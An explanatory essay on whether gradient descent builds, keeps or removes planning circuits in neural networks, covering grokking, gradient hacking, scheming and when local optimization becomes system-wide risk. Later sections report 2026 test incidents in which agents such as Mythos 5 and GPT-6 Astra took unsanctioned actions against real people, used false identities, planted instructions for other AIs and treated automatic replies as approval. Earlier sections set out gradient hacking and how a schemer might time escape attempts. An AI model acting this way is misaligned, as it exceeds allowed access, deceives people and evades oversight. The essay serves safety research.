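### How far the comparison with networks holds

Richard Ngo holds that the principles of agency are scale-free, meaning that they apply at many levels, from the parts of a mind to whole societies. If so, evidence from economics, sociology and politics can help explain AI systems. He also argues that a scale-free theory of agency must cover conflict within an agent, since the biggest obstacle to achieving one goal is often the agent's other goals.

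No established theory of this kind exists. *Hierarchical Agency* calls the lack of a good mathematical description of agents composed of other agents a critical gap in AI safety. Such a description would have to treat the whole and its parts as the same type of object. A model in which agents vote and produce a contract would not meet this requirement, because a contract isn't an agent. The Banzhaf index also falls short because it measures each member's influence over a decision without treating the group as having goals.

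The main difficulty with the comparison is that people have their own aims and can bargain, whereas a circuit that adds numbers to a residual stream can't threaten to stop. AcaWiki's *The bureaucratic phenomenon* quotes Crozier as saying that a member of an organization is "free to play his own game". Musselin explains that Crozier saw power as something people exchange when they need one another's cooperation. The less one person depends on another, the less predictable they can be and the more they can ask for. The director gave in because he expected a strike, which never took place.

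Crozier's theory doesn't require people to scheme. Musselin points out that a strategy, as Crozier uses the word, is the analyst's reconstruction of why someone's behaviour makes sense, and that the person is rarely conscious of it. This makes the theory a little easier to apply to networks, since a circuit might also behave as if it were protecting its influence without representing that aim. But workers can protect a privilege that harms the factory because their interests differ from the factory's, whereas training changes every circuit to reduce the same loss. An analyst would still have to explain why training produced a circuit that behaves this way.

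Gradient descent can also rewrite a circuit directly, without a description of how it works, whereas the monopoly's managers couldn't take over the repairs without the plans and the mechanics' knowledge. How this difference affects a planner's chances of surviving depends on training dynamics, for which factories offer little guidance.

The mechanisms that depend only on a unit's position carry over best from organizations to neural networks. Without bargaining, a component can matter because it handles cases that routines don't cover, because later components rely on its information, or because its contribution pushes a total past a threshold. Strikes, lobbying and hidden plans require anticipating how others will react. Most circuits can't do this, but a planner with a model of the surrounding heuristics might. Ruthenis's account of a takeover assumes such a planner.

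## Whether training strengthens or removes an optimizing circuit

A planner can steer a network only if training builds it and then keeps it. Gradient descent adjusts the planner along with every other circuit to reduce the same error, so circuits that do similar jobs affect one another's growth.

### Growth from a shared error

When one circuit reduces the error, less error remains to drive changes in the others. A circuit's growth also depends on how strong it already is. Suppose one weight sets how strongly a circuit detects a pattern, and a second sets how strongly it responds. Raising the first weight changes the output in proportion to the second. If both are near zero, the gradient for each is tiny, and the circuit hardly grows even if it would be very useful once complete.

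A simple formula captures both effects:

ds/dt = c·s·r,

where s is the circuit's strength, c is its usefulness, r is the error that remains, and ds/dt is the rate at which s changes during training.

Suppose a planner starts with a strength of 0.01 and a usefulness of 1, while a group of heuristics starts with a strength of 0.1 and a usefulness of 0.5. The network fits the task once the two strengths add up to 1, so r is 1 minus their sum. At first the heuristics gain strength five times as fast as the planner. But the planner grows twice as fast relative to its size, so when the heuristics have grown by some factor, the planner has grown by the square of that factor. Both stop growing when the heuristics have grown by a factor of 6.18, to 0.618, and the planner by a factor of 38.2, to 0.382, because no error remains.

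The planner stops strengthening at 0.38 because the heuristics have removed most of the error that would have strengthened it further. If it had started at 0.001, it would have stopped at about 0.08. On a task that requires more total strength, the error lasts longer and the planner catches up.

| Total strength the task requires | Final strength of planner | Final strength of heuristics | Planner's share |
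|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 38% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| 12 | 9 | 3 | 75% |

A varied environment can have the same effect as a hard task, because new situations keep producing errors that the existing heuristics don't fix. The model from Hubinger and colleagues also predicts more search in varied environments.

In this formula, no circuit shrinks while error remains. Developers often add weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly toward zero at each step. If decay removes a fraction d of each circuit's strength per unit of time, the formula becomes

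ds/dt = c·s·r − d·s.

A circuit now keeps its strength only if c·r is at least d. With d = 0.02, the planner keeps its strength if the remaining error is at least 0.02, but the heuristics need an error of at least 0.04. The planner therefore keeps growing, and reducing the error, after the heuristics have begun to shrink. Eventually the planner has a strength of 0.98 and the heuristics have almost none. But if the planner is harder to maintain and loses strength at a rate of 0.05, it needs an error of at least 0.05, and the heuristics eventually displace it.

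An early lead can last indefinitely unless there is decay, in which case the result depends on how useful each circuit is relative to how hard it is to maintain. The formula is only a guide to what to look for in experiments, because real circuits don't have a single strength or usefulness, and their contributions are rarely additive.

### Grokking and the cost of memorizing

In 2021 Power and colleagues reported a network that memorized its training examples but did badly on new ones until much later in training, when it began to answer those correctly too. They called this delayed generalization grokking. It was surprising because the network already answered nearly all its training examples correctly, which seemed to leave little error to drive a change.

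In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) gave an explanation similar to the formula with decay. They trained small transformers to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For 100 and 50, the answer is 37. A network can memorize the answers it sees or learn a calculation that works for all 12,769 pairs.

The total loss in these experiments is

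L = prediction error + α·½‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the parameters and α sets the strength of weight decay. Even when every answer is right, larger logits make the network more confident and lower the prediction error a little further. But larger logits usually require larger parameters, which raise the second term. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with small parameters. Training then gradually strengthens the more efficient circuit at the expense of the other.

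"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" argues that grokking needs three conditions: the network has both a memorizing and a generalizing circuit available, the generalizing one is more efficient, and it is slower to learn. In a simulation with all three, the generalizing circuit began to grow noticeably only after about 2,500 steps and then replaced the memorizing one. When the generalizing circuit was less efficient, it never grew. When both circuits learned at the same speed, generalization wasn't delayed.

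A memorizing circuit has to store something for each new example, while a general calculation handles new examples without storing more. Memorizing should therefore become less efficient as the training set grows, and the calculation should stay equally efficient. Varma and colleagues confirmed both predictions. To isolate memorization, they trained networks on random answers, which have no general pattern to learn.

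The explanation also predicts a critical size for the training set, below which memorizing is more efficient. To test this, the researchers took networks that had learned the general calculation and continued training them on a small subset of the original examples. Below the critical size, the networks lost the general ability, and their accuracy on other examples fell almost to zero. The strength of weight decay did not affect their final accuracy. Close to the critical size, the two circuits could coexist. At least six of 200 runs settled at a middling accuracy, which was 83 percent in one example.

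If planners behave the same way, a planner that developed because training was varied could fade during later training on a narrow task. The delivery robot might learn to plan while it works in hundreds of buildings, then lose the ability if its developers continue training it in only one.

But the general circuit in these networks does a fixed trigonometric calculation and doesn't compare options. Grokking is therefore evidence that training can favour general circuits, but not that it favours search. Grokking also sometimes occurs without weight decay, which Varma and colleagues say their explanation doesn't cover. They suspect that gradient descent itself has an effect similar to weight decay's, but weaker. They also expect realistic networks to contain many circuits with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies. A planner might therefore strengthen or weaken gradually, without a sudden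 transition that researchers would notice.

### Whether gradient descent prefers general circuits

A related explanation of grokking doesn't depend on weight decay. *Hypothesis: gradient descent prefers general circuits* (Pope, 2022) bases its explanation on how often training supports a circuit. In a set of 1,000 training examples, a circuit that handles 100 of them gets support 100 times per pass through the set, while a circuit that handles only one gets support once, and updates for the other 999 can erode it. Shallow circuits form first because they are easier to form, but more general ones should eventually replace them.

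Pope counts a circuit as general if it gives correct answers for many training examples, even if it has only memorized them and would fail on new ones. In the formula, this generality raises c. It would help a planner only if many training examples called for planning. A planner that helps on one trip in 100 would get less support than a rule about doors that helps on every trip.

Readers questioned the step in which general circuits replace shallow ones. A shallow circuit helps the network get answers right, so removing it makes the network worse at first. One reader compared this with metals, whose small crystals rarely merge into a single large one even when that would lower the metal's energy, because the atoms would first have to pass through higher-energy states. A network might similarly keep its shallow circuits indefinitely.

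Another reader replied that a network with many parameters nearly always has some direction in which it can improve. If it contains two methods, A and B, for the same calculation, its output could be

a·A + (1 − a)·B,

and training could lower a from 1 to 0 without making any answer worse. The first reader answered that this only removes one of two finished methods and doesn't explain how the second one came to exist. The reader who had proposed the mixture conceded that a network probably wouldn't develop two separate methods of multiplication by itself.

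The objection seems right that training would struggle to build a planner, but weaker as an argument that training would remove one. Once a planner works, training can smoothly shift weight to it, and weight decay favors this shift. Before it works, the planner offers little improvement, and the heuristics have already reduced the error. *Value Formation* tries to explain how a planner could still form by describing a series of steps from separate heuristics to search, each of which helps immediately.

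Rohin Shah, who later worked on the efficiency explanation, suggested in the comments that most networks do gradually combine shallow circuits into slightly more general ones. He thought grokking occurs only in tasks with no useful intermediate steps, where a network has to go directly from memorizing to the full calculation. Readers tried to help decide between the explanations by raising the learning rate partway through training, but the results varied by task and were largely inconclusive.

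A different view is that training mostly improves whatever already works. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* argues that refining an existing strategy is usually easier than replacing it, even with a simpler one, and predicts that training will tend to find combinations of shallow circuits. This is close to the first row of the table, where the planner doesn't overtake the heuristics because of their early lead.

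Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues later applied the idea of shared support to language models in *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition*. They propose that language models generalize when different examples push the parameters in the same direction, which produces solutions that the examples share, and they report that this helps explain how circuits emerge. Their work supports Pope's general idea more than any claim about planners, because a shared solution can be a heuristic.

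### A flexible strategy that fades

The reverse of grokking also happens. A network can develop a flexible strategy early and later replace it with stored responses, even though it keeps getting better at its training task.

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) showed this for in-context learning, the ability to learn a new task from examples in the input without any change to the parameters. The researchers trained 12-layer transformers on sequences of eight labeled handwritten characters and a ninth for the network to label. Three of the eight were of the same kind as the ninth, so the network could find a match and copy its label. But each kind of character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could also memorize the labels.

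To see which strategy the network used, Singh and colleagues randomly relabelled the characters 0 or 1 in each test sequence. Memorized labels don't help on this test, so a network can beat chance only by using the examples in the sequence. Accuracy rose early in training and then declined, while the training loss kept falling. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps, whereas earlier researchers had stopped at 500,000, before the decline.

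Wider networks kept the ability longer, as did networks that had more kinds of character to learn, but deeper networks did not reliably do so. Width helped networks memorize labels but didn't consistently help those that could succeed only by reading the examples. Singh and colleagues concluded that the two strategies probably compete for room in the residual stream, and that a wider stream lets them interfere less.

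Moderate weight decay stopped the decline, at least for as long as Singh and colleagues trained their networks, while memorization weakened. The efficiency explanation would predict this if reading the examples takes smaller parameters than storing every label. But the networks were small, the task was artificial, and the study did not test large language models. Natural language has many different words, some common and most rare, and both properties delayed the decline in their experiments.

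Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, then examined the internals of a simpler network with two attention layers. They found that the strategy that replaces in-context learning relies only partly on memorization. The network memorizes which label belongs to a character, then copies that label from wherever it appears in the sequence.

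They measured the balance between the strategies by swapping the two labels in the sequence. The network gives the swapped label when it relies on the sequence and the original label when it relies on its memory. Early in training it mostly relied on the sequence. Later it used the two strategies equally often, and by the end it relied on its memory every time.

The two strategies use the same second layer, which finds a label and copies it to the output. Only the first layer changes. At first it passes information to the second layer about which character came just before each label, and later it stops. The researchers checked this by taking networks from earlier in training and replacing their second layer with the one from the end of training. The swap made little difference to the behaviour of networks taken from after the first phase of learning.

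Because the strategies shared a layer, they helped each other as well as competing. When Singh and colleagues trained networks on data where only in-context learning could succeed, the networks learned slowly. Networks given a second layer from a network that had finished training on the ordinary data learned quickly. In-context learning therefore emerged more easily when it wasn't the only strategy available. But when a network had already fully learned the memory-based strategy, in-context learning never appeared.

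Their mathematical model of this has, in outline, the form

L = (A + μ)·B + α·C,

where A measures how far in-context learning is from complete and B does the same for the memory-based strategy. Both depend on the shared second layer, so improving that layer lowers both. C is large when the first layer contains parts of both strategies, which represents their competition. The number μ is the small error that remains even when in-context learning is complete. If μ is above zero, the memory-based strategy eventually replaces in-context learning, although it takes longer to learn. If μ is zero, the faster strategy can stay, because completing it already removes the error.

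The researchers used this to predict how to preserve in-context learning. Matching a character to a different drawing of it is imprecise, which could explain why some error remains. When they made one example identical to the character the network had to label, in-context learning persisted. The same change worked in 12-layer networks.

The experiments show that flexibility alone doesn't keep a circuit in place, because even a small advantage for stored responses can displace it over time. They don't show what would happen to a planner, since copying a label isn't search. They also complicate the first formula, in which heuristics can only reduce the error available to the planner. If heuristics and a planner share parts, learning the heuristics could help build the planner, and parts of the planner could survive in the heuristics after it stops planning.

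### Whether training removes harmful circuits

In an essay on why AI will be easy to control, Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argue that if an AI secretly plans to kill people, gradient descent will make it less likely to do so. They reason that training can rebuild the circuitry used for the plot into something that improves performance.

A critic replied that an AI can do well in training with a wide range of goals. An AI whose goal is unrelated to people's interests will still score highly if it understands that it needs a high score to achieve that goal. Gradient descent will then improve the AI's ability to score well, but there will be no pressure to change its goal. On this view, no known loss function removes parameters just because they might lead to a harmful plan in the future.

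Both arguments are partly right, because they apply to different circuits. A circuit that only plots against people has zero usefulness in training, so a weight decay of 0.02 halves its strength about every 35 units of time. Training may also reuse its parameters for something else before then. If the plotting makes the network do worse in training, the error signal weakens the circuit directly.

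A wrong target inside a useful planner is harder to remove. Suppose that in every building where the delivery robot trains, the room that should receive the parcel also has a blue door. A planner that heads for the blue door makes the same trips as one that heads for the right room. Training strengthens the planner because it is useful, but the loss is the same for both targets. Weight decay would favour the right target only if representing it took smaller parameters than representing the blue door, and the blue door might well take smaller ones.

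Pope and Belrose could reply that an AI that hides its goal has to do extra work, such as reasoning about when to behave well, and that training would remove this work. This would make training somewhat more likely to produce an AI that simply wants to do the task. How much more likely depends on the amount of extra work, which could be small if the AI already uses the same circuits to reason about what people want when it does the task.

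Weight decay is also weaker against circuits that share parts with other circuits. In the two-layer network, the second layer remained after the network completely changed its strategy, because the new strategy still used it. If a harmful planner were built mostly from useful components, training could remove little of it without damaging other abilities.

### Patterns that sustain themselves

The circuits discussed so far affect training only by reducing error or using parameters. In *Demons in Imperfect Search*, John Wentworth asks whether something inside an optimization process can come to direct that process. He compares gradient descent to a ball that rolls down a hilly landscape and responds only to the ground nearby. Small ridges deflect the ball. If two ridges push it in different directions, it follows only one of them, and that ridge keeps affecting its path. Over time, the ball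 tends to end up beside ridges that are good at keeping it there.

Wentworth calls these self-sustaining patterns demons, a looser term than the older "optimization daemon" because they don't have to be intelligent. His examples come from outside machine learning. In most organisms that reproduce sexually, each of a gene's two variants has an equal chance of reaching the offspring. Some variants raise their own chance and spread even if they harm the organism. A gene that leads to more sons can, in an extreme case, leave a species with so few females that it dies out. One reader doubted this, since selection should favour daughters when males are common, but then found that it works if the gene is on the Y chromosome, which only males carry.

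Another example is a company that tries to maximize profit but can choose only among actions that look good to its managers. Some of those actions change how the company evaluates managers, and then what looks good to managers is even less connected to profit.

Another forum user tested the idea by running gradient descent, with some random noise, on the function

L(x) = −x₀ + ε Σ xⱼ·hⱼ(x),

where the sum runs over 16 patterns of hills, hⱼ, and ε is small. The loss falls steadily as x₀ rises, which represents ordinary progress. Each pattern becomes stronger as its own coordinate xⱼ grows. If its slopes also push that coordinate up, the pattern reinforces itself.

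For about 2,500 steps, x₀ rose steadily. A group of patterns then began to reinforce themselves, and by step 4,000 they had trapped the search in a valley. But the function was built so that patterns could reinforce themselves, and its author said it didn't show how common this is. Another reader got a similar result with only one pattern, which suggests that the search may just get stuck on the first ridge it reaches, without selecting among ridges.

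Wentworth leaves open what makes a landscape produce demons. A demon requires competition among patterns and a lasting advantage for those that hold the search best, so ordinary local minima (valleys that gradient descent can't leave) aren't enough. Nobody in the discussion showed this happening in a neural network. Developers also have remedies that natural selection lacks, such as restarting from a saved copy of the network or retraining it from different starting values.

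### Gradient hacking

A planner that understands its own training might deliberately try to influence it. Hubinger's *Gradient hacking* introduced the term "gradient hacking" for when a deceptive mesa-optimizer acts to make gradient descent update it in a particular way. For example, it might try to stop training from changing its goal.

The simplest method would be for the planner to make the whole network perform badly whenever its target changes, so that training leaves the target alone. *Extremely naive gradient hacking doesn't work* argues that basic properties of gradient descent rule this out, and a small calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose a number g represents the planner's target, and the ordinary training error is (g − 1)², so training favours g = 1. The planner starts with g = 0. It keeps a copy of the target, g₀, which is also 0, and makes the output worse when the two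 differ. The loss is then

L = (g − 1)² + k(g − g₀)²,

where k sets how severely the planner punishes a change.

At the start, g and g₀ are equal, so the penalty and its slope are both zero. Gradient descent moves g a little toward 1. Training can then reduce the penalty by moving g₀ toward g, because the copy is also a parameter. It can also lower k. Both g and g₀ end up at 1. If the steps are small, even a very large k only makes the change take about twice as long.

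A planner could instead let the network fail completely once its target has changed by more than some threshold. But the gradient measures the effect of tiny changes from the current parameters, so it doesn't reflect a sudden failure further away. Training wouldn't start to avoid the failure until a step had already crossed the threshold.

In *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking*, Leo Gao argues that an agent inside a network can't reshape the loss landscape, although gradient hacking is usually described that way. With fixed training data, the loss is a fixed function of the parameters, and that function already accounts for what the agent would do at every parameter setting. The agent is only part of the network at some point on the landscape.

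Gao distinguishes convergent from nonconvergent gradient hackers, which people often confuse. A convergent gradient hacker sits at a minimum of the training loss, so gradient descent stops there even though the network has a dangerous goal. The blue-door planner could sit at such a minimum without doing anything to protect itself. A nonconvergent gradient hacker would have to prevent gradient descent from reaching a minimum, which means keeping the network's performance worse than it could be. Training would then tend to change the hacker to reduce the resulting error.

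Attempts to build a gradient hacker have failed so far. *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* summarizes a long discussion in which members of EleutherAI, an AI research group, tried to design one by hand. They found neither a good example nor a proof that none can exist. *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, reports similar failures. It argues that gradient hacking is extremely hard when developers supply the training examples and draw them independently, and probably impossible under an ideal form of gradient descent. Its author concedes that the failures might reflect a lack of creativity. People's failure to design a gradient hacker is also only indirect evidence about what a much more capable planner could do.

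These arguments depend on the training data being fixed. In reinforcement learning, a network's actions determine which situations it learns from, and developers also train language models on text that models have written. If the delivery robot's planner always avoids the east wing, the robot makes no mistakes there for training to correct. This can happen even if the planner does nothing to resist gradient descent and has no information about training. Developers can counter this by making the robot explore or by choosing some of its trips themselves. To cause a particular change to its parameters, the planner would also have to predict how its choice of trips would produce that change, which is much harder than avoiding the east wing.

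## Whether optimization in a few contexts is enough for risk to the whole system

A planner that survives training may still affect very few outcomes. The delivery robot's planner might change where the robot goes only when a corridor is blocked. How dangerous this is depends on what the robot can do on those trips and whether their effects accumulate.

### A small push that never changes direction

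Suppose 100 heuristics vote for or against an action, and each vote is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A planner always adds 2 in favour. The heuristics' votes typically sum to about 10 above or below zero (the square root of 100), so the planner's push is relatively small. The action wins about 58 percent of the time, if a coin toss settles ties.

Now suppose 100 such decisions all affect the same quantity, such as the balance of an account. The planner contributes 200 votes, all for the same side. The heuristics contribute 10,000 independent votes, which mostly cancel and typically leave a total about 100 from zero. The planner's side wins about 98 percent of the time.

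| Decisions | Planner's total push | Typical size of the heuristics' total | Planner's side ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 58% |
| 25 | 50 | 50 | 84% |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 98% |
| 400 | 800 | 200 | over 99.9% |

The planner's push grows in proportion to the number of decisions, while the random total grows only with the square root of that number. Adding heuristics delays this result but doesn't prevent it. With 10,000 heuristics instead of 100, the planner needs 10,000 decisions to reach 98 percent.

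The argument assumes that the heuristics vote independently on each decision. If each one always votes the same way, 100 decisions only repeat the first, and the planner's side still has a 58 percent chance of winning. A slight bias against the planner is also enough to stop it. If every heuristic votes against the action 51 percent of the time, the 100 votes average −2, which exactly cancels the planner's push. Independent votes are a reasonable model of small random mistakes but a poor model of learned rules such as the robot's caution near stairs, which pushes the same way on every trip.

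The other assumption is that nothing undoes the planner's earlier gains. Suppose the heuristics also respond to the running total x, and remove a tenth of it at each step. Ignoring the random votes, each step changes the total to

0.9x + 2.

The total is 2 after one step, 3.8 after two and about 13 after ten. It levels off at 20, where the heuristics remove the 2 that the planner adds at each step. Without correction it would have reached 200 after 100 steps and 2,000 after 1,000. With the random votes included, the total typically varies by about 23 around that level of 20. The planner still influences the direction, since its side is ahead about 81 percent of the time however long the process runs.

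The limit is the push divided by the rate of correction. It would be 4 if the heuristics removed half the total at each step, and 200 if they removed a hundredth. Whether a limit of 20 is safe depends on the total at which damage starts.

Some real-world quantities accumulate because nobody resets them, such as money that leaves an account in small amounts, access rights that nobody revokes, and copies of private data on other people's computers. Others return toward a fixed reference. A robot that reads door numbers keeps correcting its estimate of its position, and a shop that counts its stock every night finds yesterday's losses before they grow.

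Many settings are in between, because people correct only the deviations they notice. An auditor who ignores differences below 5 euros will let a loss of 2 euros per transaction continue, and 20,000 euros will be missing after 10,000 transactions. Noticing a deviation also requires a fixed reference. If the auditor compares each day's balance only with the day before, a steady loss looks normal.

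### Search that takes many passes

Search that occurs only in certain contexts may not be located in any particular part of the network. Suppose the robot's network only reacts in each pass. It can name a corridor, add two distances, or pick the smaller of two numbers, but it can't compare whole routes. If software feeds each output back as input, the network can write down a route of 120 metres and then one of 95, keep the shorter one, and go on to a third. After a few dozen passes it has compared the options and picked the shortest, so the network and its text together meet the definition of an optimizer.

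The text holds the objective, the candidates and the best result so far, while the network supplies the reactions. This also removes the limit on depth, because each pass through the network takes the previous pass's output as input. With 40 blocks per pass, 1,000 passes allow 40,000 blocks of computation in sequence.

In an agent, the software also carries out the actions the model writes and adds the results to the text, so the agent can test an option by trying it. Someone could run the steering test on such a search by replacing "room 12" with "room 30" in the text, without changing any parameters.

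A search of this kind led to an incident in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, describes a test in which agents, deliberately given access to the open internet, had to find protected data in a simulated computer network. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried the intended methods and failed. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), it then wrongly concluded that a real, unrelated software project belonged to the system it had to break into. It tried to add harmful code to the project, and when a maintainer objected, it used false identities to press for approval. The maintainer refused again, and the agent ran out of time.

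Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI's explanation is that the agent had a difficult objective and kept looking for a way to achieve it. Trying options and dropping those that fail is search, at least in a loose sense, and the agent did this over many steps.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the same behaviour further, using replays that restart the model from a point in the record of the run. By Infobae's account, the model began the attack in 83 percent of these replays. When Anthropic's researchers added a warning to the model's notes before the attack started, saying that its actions could harm real people, the figure fell to 13 percent. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2 percent of replays, or 5 percent when it had evidence that it was dealing with real developers.

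Anthropic calls this "momentum", meaning that after several steps the model came to believe its approach was sound because of its own progress notes. If that is right, the model set its direction during a short period when it could still have chosen differently, and mostly continued that way afterward. The warning prevented most of the attacks when given at an early point, but someone who tried it at random points in the run would conclude that it hardly works.

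AISI got a less encouraging result. The Indian Express's *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that AISI's researchers repeatedly edited a summary of the model's work so far to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, but the rate of attack did not fall. Timing may explain the difference, since the model may already have been committed to its course of action when it read the summary. But the two teams also used different set-ups, so the warning itself may have mattered as much as its timing.

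### A goal consulted now and then

A planner with a harmful goal doesn't have to run often to be dangerous. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a model that behaves well in training because it expects this to bring it power later. The model has to work out only once that good behaviour serves its goal, but it also has to check "with adequate frequency and accuracy" whether it has an opportunity to escape human control. Until it does, it can mostly act just like a model whose goal is to score well.

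How often the model needs to check for opportunities depends on how long they last. Suppose it checks on a random 1 percent of its tasks. It then has about a 40 percent chance of noticing an opportunity that lasts 50 tasks, and a 99 percent chance of noticing one that lasts 500. An experimenter who looked for this reasoning on the other 99 percent of tasks would find nothing.

Carlsmith nevertheless counts the extra reasoning as an argument against scheming. In his rough calculation, a network can carry out nearly 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and working out that good behaviour serves its goal takes ten of them. That is about 0.1 percent of the computation, which could have gone toward scoring well. A schemer's goal may be simpler to represent, but he estimates that this would save at most 0.0001 percent of the parameters. He therefore thinks the extra computation outweighs the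 saving in parameters, but adds that both differences may be too small to affect training.

The calculation assumes that the model repeats the reasoning for every input. A model with some form of memory could store the conclusion instead, which would take much less computation. Carlsmith points out that storing it is risky for the schemer. Once "do well in training" is a stored rule that works, training might keep the rule and remove the goal that led to it, which would turn the planner into a heuristic.

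Checking for opportunities is harder to do with little effort. Carlsmith compares it to deciding when to attempt a coup in a state where the police watch everyone, control much of the information and keep setting traps. A model that checks rarely and briefly would probably fall for a trap. A model that checks thoroughly takes effort away from its tasks, and training may penalize that. If a model waits for an unmistakable opportunity, it may help people make AI safer in the meantime.

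He also mentions a more speculative argument, which he gives little weight. If two people stack bricks for a million years, the one who loves stacking bricks will probably do it better than the one waiting to be paid. Flexible reasoning about a distant goal may be a poor substitute for many small tastes and habits for the task itself. This counts against a model that reasons its way to every action, but much less against a mostly heuristic network with one scheming part, because the heuristics could do the task while the scheming part only checked occasionally.

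Carlsmith found none of his arguments about what training would select very forceful.

### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

AISI ran its task 122 times across seven models. In 10 runs, or 8 percent, it found a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people or organizations. The rate varied widely between models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
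|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Even the 21 percent for Mythos 5 is an average over very different runs. Most of the actions came from a single agent during one sustained line of activity. The other unsanctioned behaviour included attempts to plant instructions where other AI systems might follow them.

The circumstances also mattered. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. But in some runs the agent behaved this way even with all the information it needed. AISI's testers had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse and had not told the agents to leave outside people alone. AISI warns that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and can't say how likely they are elsewhere.

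The replays suggest that the rate of unsanctioned action can depend heavily on context. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays from the chosen point, although only 21 percent of its original runs contained any unsanctioned action. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that three other models Anthropic placed in similar conditions began the attack in 0 to 13 percent of replays. This comparison is biased because the starting point came from a run in which Mythos 5 had already worked its way toward the attack.

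How common an event looks depends on which cases are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers earlier cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. A search of about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have had internet access found three incidents, or one in 47,000. Anthropic later found a fourth, then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. That rate is reassuring about Claude's work as a whole, but it is weak evidence about what happens when a model has access, because in a huge number of those transcripts the model had no way to reach anyone.

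### What the behaviour leaves open

The incident doesn't show what inside Mythos 5 produced its actions. A planner might have compared ways of reaching the data and directed the rest of the network. A set of heuristics could have produced the same actions, with one rule for trying something less usual after a failure, another for answering objections, and no part that compared plans. Or the whole network could have contributed to every step.

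The incident shows that an ordinary goal can lead to harm when an agent looks widely for ways to achieve it and the limits on its actions are weak. It isn't evidence of a planner with a hidden goal of its own, because Anthropic concluded that the model stayed focused on the task the testers had given it.

The model's written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so its stated view of the harm didn't control what it did. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

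The mistakes also all made it easier for the model to continue, whereas random mistakes would partly cancel out over a long run. According to The Indian Express, the model's faulty arguments were always that its targets were simulated, never that they were real. AISI describes this as motivated reasoning. A planner could be making excuses for a course it has already chosen, but training could equally have left the model with a habit of treating difficult situations as tests. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to change the model's internal record of the goal, or of whether the target is real, just before the attack begins, and see which change alters the outcome.

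### What turns a local search into a wider risk

A search can do damage outside the model only if the system can take actions with serious consequences. If the robot's planner aims for a room that is off limits, a locked door keeps the robot out. AISI's testers had given agents internet access so that they could download tools, but it also let the agents reach real people. In Anthropic's four earlier incidents, a configuration error had given the models internet access. Access is hard to limit in advance when an agent searches well, because the agent can find uses for it that nobody foresaw.

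A weak or unreliable influence can eventually succeed if it persists, because small pushes can add up, as in the voting example, and attempts can be repeated. If a reviewer catches 95 percent of harmful changes and each review is independent, a single attempt has a 5 percent chance of getting through, while the chance that at least one of twenty attempts gets through is 64 percent. In practice, a reviewer who has caught one attempt may become more suspicious, as the maintainer's second refusal suggests.

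An agent's influence can also persist after its run ends. One of AISI's agents left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same task, and included instructions for reusing accounts and materials it had set up. Later agents found and used these. An experimenter who treated the 122 runs as independent would miss this influence.

The remaining condition is that nobody corrects the behaviour. In the worst case at AISI, a person read the proposed code and refused it. AISI's own monitoring raised an alarm on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on someone being careful and could easily have been different. In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

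Some checks fail to correct a system's behavior. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes a later set of AISI simulations in which GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic instruction to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it wrote in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

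How often a planner causes harm depends partly on how many tasks give it the chance and how often reviewers stop it. Suppose a model carries out a million tasks and 1,000 of them offer a harmful action with serious consequences. If a planner takes the action in 200 of these and reviewers stop 95 percent of the attempts, ten get through, or one task in 100,000. If reviewers stop only half, or if ten times as many tasks offer the action, 100 get through, even with the same planner.

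A planner that can take an irreversible step, such as publishing private data, may need to control the network's behavior only once to do lasting harm, and correction helps only if it comes before that step. Harm can also occur without search, since emergent misalignment can spread from an adapter that only reacts. But a harmful reaction tends to repeat itself, so people have a chance to recognize and block it, while an agent that searches can respond to the block by trying something else.
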